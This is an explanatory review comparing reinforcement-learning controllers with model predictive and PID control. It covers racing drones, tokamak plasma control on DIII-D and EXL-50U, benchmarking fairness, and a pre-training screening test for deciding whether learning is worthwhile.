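Networks that flew the drone faster were less reliable. The most cautious of the six completed 38 of 43 flights, about 15 minutes in the air, while the one that was fastest in the time trial completed five of seven. Both of its crashes began when the accelerometer reached its 16 g limit in tight manoeuvres, which corrupted the drone's estimate of its position.

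Bahnam and colleagues then changed the estimator to use accelerations predicted by a drone model whenever the sensor saturated. Two of four flights had crashed before the change, and all three flights after it succeeded. If half of all flights still crashed, three successes in a row would happen one time in eight, so the flights alone are weak evidence. But the new estimator also correctly reconstructed the path of a crashed flight from its recorded data. This model-free controller therefore relied on a drone model in flight as well as in training.

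*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, a 2025 paper from a rival team, describes an entry with separate modules for estimation, planning and control. The entry reached 43.2 kilometres per hour in the time trial, compared with just over 100 for Bahnam and colleagues' drone. The teams' vision software also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the controllers alone.

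### Plasma in tokamaks

A tokamak holds a ring of hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and its controller adjusts the currents in the surrounding coils, often within a millisecond. The standard method reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors, then applies PID control, which responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

In 2022, on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland, Degrave and colleagues demonstrated a policy that was trained with deep reinforcement learning and works directly from sensor signals. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites later work for the DIII-D tokamak in the United States and for EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China, some of it in simulation.

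Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used soft actor-critic to train controllers in a plasma simulator. Each controller needed about 500,000 one-millisecond steps, or a little over eight minutes of simulated plasma. During training, the critic received exact information available only in a simulator, which roughly halved the training time. The actor received noisy sensor signals, as it would on the real machine.

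Subbotin and colleagues' first controllers were affected by an error in the simulated drift. The simulated plasma had no auxiliary heating and cooled during every run. On the real machine, with strong heating, one of these controllers produced coil currents 15 per cent lower in total, and the plasma's outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. For the next set, they used measured temperature and density profiles and held them constant during each simulated run. With these controllers, the error no longer grew with plasma pressure.

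In 11 discharges, one of the new controllers usually kept the average error from the target shape below 1.2 centimetres. The X-point, where the plasma boundary crosses itself, was typically about 4 centimetres off target vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the currents at the plasma's edge, which their training did not control. They did not run the standard PID controller on the same task, so the trial shows that the method works on DIII-D but not that it improves on PID control.

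Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, did make that comparison. Without control, the plasma's vertical position is unstable. Of 251 discharges in one period, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical movement caused 77 per cent of those. Xing and colleagues trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation for 100,000 steps, about ten seconds of simulated plasma, on a circuit model reconstructed from a single discharge.

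The controllers were first compared in simulation, on a model of a different discharge. The error column lists the integral of position error multiplied by time, which gives more weight to later errors.

| Controller | Time-weighted error ($10^{-5}$ m·s²) | Average coil voltage (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral action | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
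| Reinforcement learning | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Reinforcement learning with integral action | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

Adding integral action to the LQR controller cut its error by a factor of ten, so its poor result was largely due to the lack of integral action rather than to model-based control itself. The PID baseline's integral action was more than twelve times weaker than in the settings Xing and colleagues give for the real machine, so it was not quite the controller in daily use. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how each controller handled steady errors.

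On the real tokamak, the learned policy took control in more than ten discharges, for 200 milliseconds in one of them. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, comparable to that of PID control, and the policy used less actuator effort. The lower effort was a by-product, since the reward counted only the position error.

Learned models can also support a more conventional controller. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a test of this on the MAST Upgrade tokamak in Britain. Virtual circuits are combinations of coil currents that each change one feature of the plasma's shape.

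### Learning on the machine itself

*DayDreamer* trained a walking robot without a simulator, using a world model learned from the robot's own experience. Soft actor-critic, which has no such model, learned to roll the same robot over but not to make it stand or walk. A fall does little harm to a small robot, but early training errors on a real tokamak or racing drone would be unsafe.

| Trial | Where a model enters | Time on the plant | Baseline and its tuning | Result and failures |
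|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned racing policy, Song and colleagues | Training simulator | 15 laps on the most powerful drone | Two predictive controllers, one needing expert tuning at the track | 5.35 s laps and 85% success on the comparison drone |
| Contouring control, Song and colleagues | Planning in flight | Laps on the same track | The learned policy, with no tuning on the real drone | 5.54 s laps and 50% success |
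| Camera-guided racing, Bahnam and colleagues | Training simulator and position estimator | About 15 minutes for the most cautious network | Rival teams and human pilots | Won the race; sensor faults caused several crashes |
| DIII-D plasma shape, Subbotin and colleagues | Training simulator | 0.5 to 3 s in early discharges | Target shape only | Shape error usually under 1.2 cm; X-point about 4 cm off |
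| EXL-50U vertical position, Xing and colleagues | Training simulator | Over ten discharges, 0.2 s in one | The machine's operational PID controller | Similar accuracy with less actuator effort |
| *DayDreamer* walking robot | World model learned on the robot | About an hour, including training | Soft actor-critic on the same robot | Walked; the baseline only rolled over |

The plants run only briefly in these trials. An hour on a robot or a few seconds of plasma can reveal a missing heating term or a saturated sensor, but not the slow effects of bearing wear or actuator ageing.

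Simulation predicted some hardware results much better than others. Bahnam and colleagues found that real completion times closely matched the simulated average, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator left out errors in the drone's vision. In Song and colleagues' trial, the learned policy's success rate fell from 100 per cent in the realistic simulator to 85 per cent on the real drone, while that of contouring control rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A more detailed simulator can therefore still overestimate real performance. Similarly, a policy that balanced in Xu and Tran's detailed simulation of their cart failed on the apparatus.

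### Why learned controllers beat model predictive control

*Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on autonomous racing, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of handling, where the tyres are about to lose grip. Reinforcement learning's wins in such trials are weak evidence about the value of doing without a model. In Song and colleagues' trial, for instance, the learner and both predictive controllers used the same model.

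Song and colleagues looked for the cause with two tests in simulation. In the first, reinforcement learning and MPC both had to follow the time-optimal trajectory with the same quadratic cost. MPC followed it more closely, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. Both controllers failed under realistic aerodynamics.

The next experiment compared two policies trained with the same learning algorithm and no domain randomisation. One policy followed the trajectory, and the other received a reward for progress towards the next gate. Only the gate-progress policy passed every gate in the realistic simulator. A drone that produces slightly less thrust than the model predicts falls behind the trajectory's schedule. A controller that tries to catch up may cut a corner and hit a gate, whereas a reward for progress allows the drone to reach the gate late.

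*Race to Recovery* gives a similar example from the Gran Turismo driving simulator, where a learned policy beat the best human lap times. The reward for progress along the track, with a penalty for hitting walls, was the same objective used in contouring control. The learner optimised that objective directly, without a planner.

A trained network has an advantage partly because it does its heavy computation during training. In flight, it needs only a few matrix multiplications, so Bahnam and colleagues could run theirs on the drone's flight-control chip. Calculating a time-optimal flight with the full drone model takes hours, and contouring control avoids this by treating the drone as a single point when it plans the path. Subbotin and colleagues make a related point about tokamaks, where a training simulator can be slow and nonlinear, but a predictive controller has to evaluate its model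 within each control step.

Unequal tuning can also make one controller look better than another. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) re-examined claims that reinforcement learning makes drones follow trajectories better than geometric control, a model-based method that calculates thrust and torque from the drone's equations of motion. Earlier studies had often tuned the geometric controller by hand while the drone hovered, then tested it on fast manoeuvres. They had trained the learned controller on the objective used for scoring, and sometimes on the manoeuvres themselves. Some had also given only the learned controller information about the upcoming path.

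Kunapuli and colleagues gave a learned controller and a geometric controller the same objective, training task and information about the path ahead, and tuned the geometric controller's eight gains automatically. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned controller scored an average reward of 14.2 out of 15 and the geometric controller 13.4. With a rigid arm attached to the drone, the learned controller scored 13.6 and the geometric controller 13.8. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control earns more reward, but in their results it did so only on the drone with the arm.

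The remaining differences depended on the task. The learned controller corrected large errors faster, while the geometric controller eventually settled more precisely. When the drone with the arm had 1.09 seconds to catch a thrown ball, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, the learned controller caught 99 per cent and the geometric controller caught 97 per cent.

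One of their tests measures the effect of missing dynamics. They trained and tuned both controllers without motor lag or thrust limits, then restored these effects for the test. The learned policy's average reward was 2.9, compared with 13.1 for a policy trained on the realistic dynamics. The geometric controller scored 12.7 with gains tuned on the simplified model and 12.6 with gains tuned on the realistic one. As in Svedlund and colleagues' motor example, the model-free learner was far more sensitive to dynamics that its designers had left out. When only the mass, inertia and available thrust varied, by up to 20 per cent, the learner kept a modest lead over the geometric controller.

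Model accuracy affects which controller does better, even when the objective and tuning are fair. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, cite a study of adaptive cruise control in which reinforcement learning beat MPC when model errors were large and performed about equally well when they were small. In a 2017 study of a cart and pendulum that they also cite, MPC did better if engineers could remove the model error by identifying the plant's parameters, and reinforcement learning did better only when a large enough error remained.

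### Methods with stability proofs

The learned controllers in the hardware trials had no proofs that they would stabilise their plants. Such proofs come mostly from adaptive dynamic programming, the control-theory branch of reinforcement learning that includes the continuous-time methods of Vamvoudakis, Vrabie and Lewis. In their 2018 review, *Reinforcement learning for control*, Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues noted that this branch is dedicated to stability, but they still called stable reinforcement learning "effectively an open area".

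Most of the evidence for the continuous-time methods comes from simulations, such as those of the F-16, the power system and the hypersonic vehicle. Chowdhary and Johnson flight-tested an adaptive controller, and AL-Sunni and colleagues demonstrated a safety filter on real hardware, but neither was a complete actor-critic. These examples are only a sample of a large literature, so laboratory trials of complete continuous-time actor-critics may exist.

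Xing and colleagues' full circuit model of the EXL-50U plasma has 386 state variables, most of them currents in the surrounding metal. A quadratic critic for that model would need 74,691 weights and a measurement of every current. Their reduced model has only two, the plasma's vertical position and velocity, so a quadratic critic for it would need three weights.

Even then, the learner would have to adapt to a changing plant. Xing and colleagues update their simulator's $A$ and $B$ matrices every 10 milliseconds to follow the discharge, and in the case they describe, the policy controlled the real machine for 200 milliseconds. Policy iteration would have to collect varied data, solve for the weights and change the gain within a small part of that time. A convergence proof that assumes a fixed plant does not cover a plant that changes during learning.

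### A screening test before training

Training a learner just to find out whether it beats a predictive controller can waste hours of computation. Schulte and colleagues propose a test that rules out unpromising problems before training. It requires a model and recordings from the plant, and its two parts check whether the model's errors matter for control and whether a learner could predict them.

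The test begins by estimating how large the model's errors can be. It finds a set of disturbances wide enough for the model to reproduce every recorded trajectory. It then draws random disturbances from this set and simulates two predictive controllers. The nominal controller assumes that there is no disturbance, while the oracle knows the whole disturbance sequence in advance. If their costs in one run are $c_{\text{nom}}$ and $c_{\text{oracle}}$, the knowledge advantage is

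$$\kappa = \text{average of }\left(1-\frac{c_{\text{oracle}}}{c_{\text{nom}}}\right).$$

If the value is near 0, even perfect knowledge would hardly reduce the cost, so the test ends with a recommendation to use MPC. If it is near 1, the disturbances account for nearly all the cost.

A high value alone does not justify learning, because the disturbances may be random. The second part therefore measures how strongly the residuals, the differences between the recorded outputs and the model's predictions, depend on the preceding state and command. It uses a coefficient between 0 and 1 that also detects nonlinear relationships.

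Chance can produce a positive coefficient even when there is no relationship. To allow for this, the test pairs the residuals from each recording with the states and commands from another, and repeats this 999 times with different pairings. The level that only about 5 per cent of these mismatched pairings reach becomes the threshold $q$. If the real coefficient is $\tilde\rho$, the learnability is

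$$\rho = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\tilde\rho-q}{1-q}\right).$$

The scalar plant, whose true drift coefficient is 1, shows why both parts are necessary. A controller designed for $\hat a = 0.9$ has a cost only 0.5 per cent above the optimum, so better knowledge would barely help. With $\hat a = 0.5$, knowing the true drift would reduce the cost by 17.5 per cent. The model's error in the rate of change is then $0.5x$, which a learner could predict exactly from the state. Random gusts might raise the cost just as much, but a learner could not predict them from the state.

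Schulte and colleagues tried the test on five simulated problems and then trained learners to check its recommendations. They tuned both the predictive controllers and the learners automatically. The table shows the average cost of the better of two algorithms, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation.

| Plant | What the model leaves out or gets wrong | $\kappa$ | $\rho$ | Recommendation | MPC cost | Best learner's cost |
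|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Random noise in the cart's velocity | 0.11 | Not needed | MPC | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Cart-pole | Random noise in all four state variables | 0.88 | 0.00 | MPC | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Cart-pole | Friction and an uneven track | 0.98 | 0.98 | Consider learning | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Stirred-tank reactor | Reaction-rate constants wrong by 10% and 5% | 0.003 | Not needed | MPC | 1,332 | 1,346 |
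| Quadrotor near the ground | Extra lift from the ground | 0.04 | Not needed | MPC | 4.07 | 4.59 |

All five recommendations were right. In the friction case, soft actor-critic beat MPC in each of five training runs, although proximal policy optimisation diverged. In the other four cases, the better learner never beat MPC. For those four, the test took about 3 to 9 minutes, while tuning and training the better learner took from 21 minutes to just over 3 hours, making the test about 7 to 21 times faster.

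The second cart-pole case shows the benefit of checking learnability as well as the potential gain. Perfect knowledge would have cut the average cost by 88 per cent, but the dependence coefficient was 0.097, just below the threshold of 0.101, so the residuals contained nothing a learner could predict.

The knowledge advantage poorly predicts how much learning will help. In the friction case it was 0.98, but soft actor-critic reduced the cost by only about 8 per cent. One reason is that the oracle knows every future disturbance, which no real controller can. Another is that the simulated disturbances are drawn independently at random from the estimated set, whereas real friction depends on the cart's motion.

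A positive result also doesn't support model-free learning in particular. The missing force in the friction case has a simple formula with a few constants, which an engineer could fit to correct the model that MPC uses. Schulte and colleagues did not include such a controller in the comparison, but the 2017 cart-pendulum study suggests that it would be a strong competitor.

Schulte and colleagues do not set a numerical boundary between a low and a high knowledge advantage, so the designer would have to judge a value such as 0.3. Estimating the set of disturbances for the test also becomes slow for larger plants. On a chain of masses and springs, it took about 2 minutes with two measured outputs, 73 minutes with eight, and more than the two-hour limit with ten.

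The recordings can also be hard to collect. The cart-pole tests used 50 simulated trajectories. On a real plant, an operator would have to collect that data under a working controller, with enough excitation to expose the model's errors. Five simulated problems, one of them favourable to learning, are too few to show how often the test would reject a problem on which a learner would have performed better.

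This mistake is most likely when learning helps in some way other than by supplying knowledge of the plant. Both controllers in the first part use MPC, so their difference in cost reflects only the information each has about the disturbances. If the model is accurate but MPC cannot optimise the real objective quickly enough, the test may favour MPC even though a learned controller would do better.
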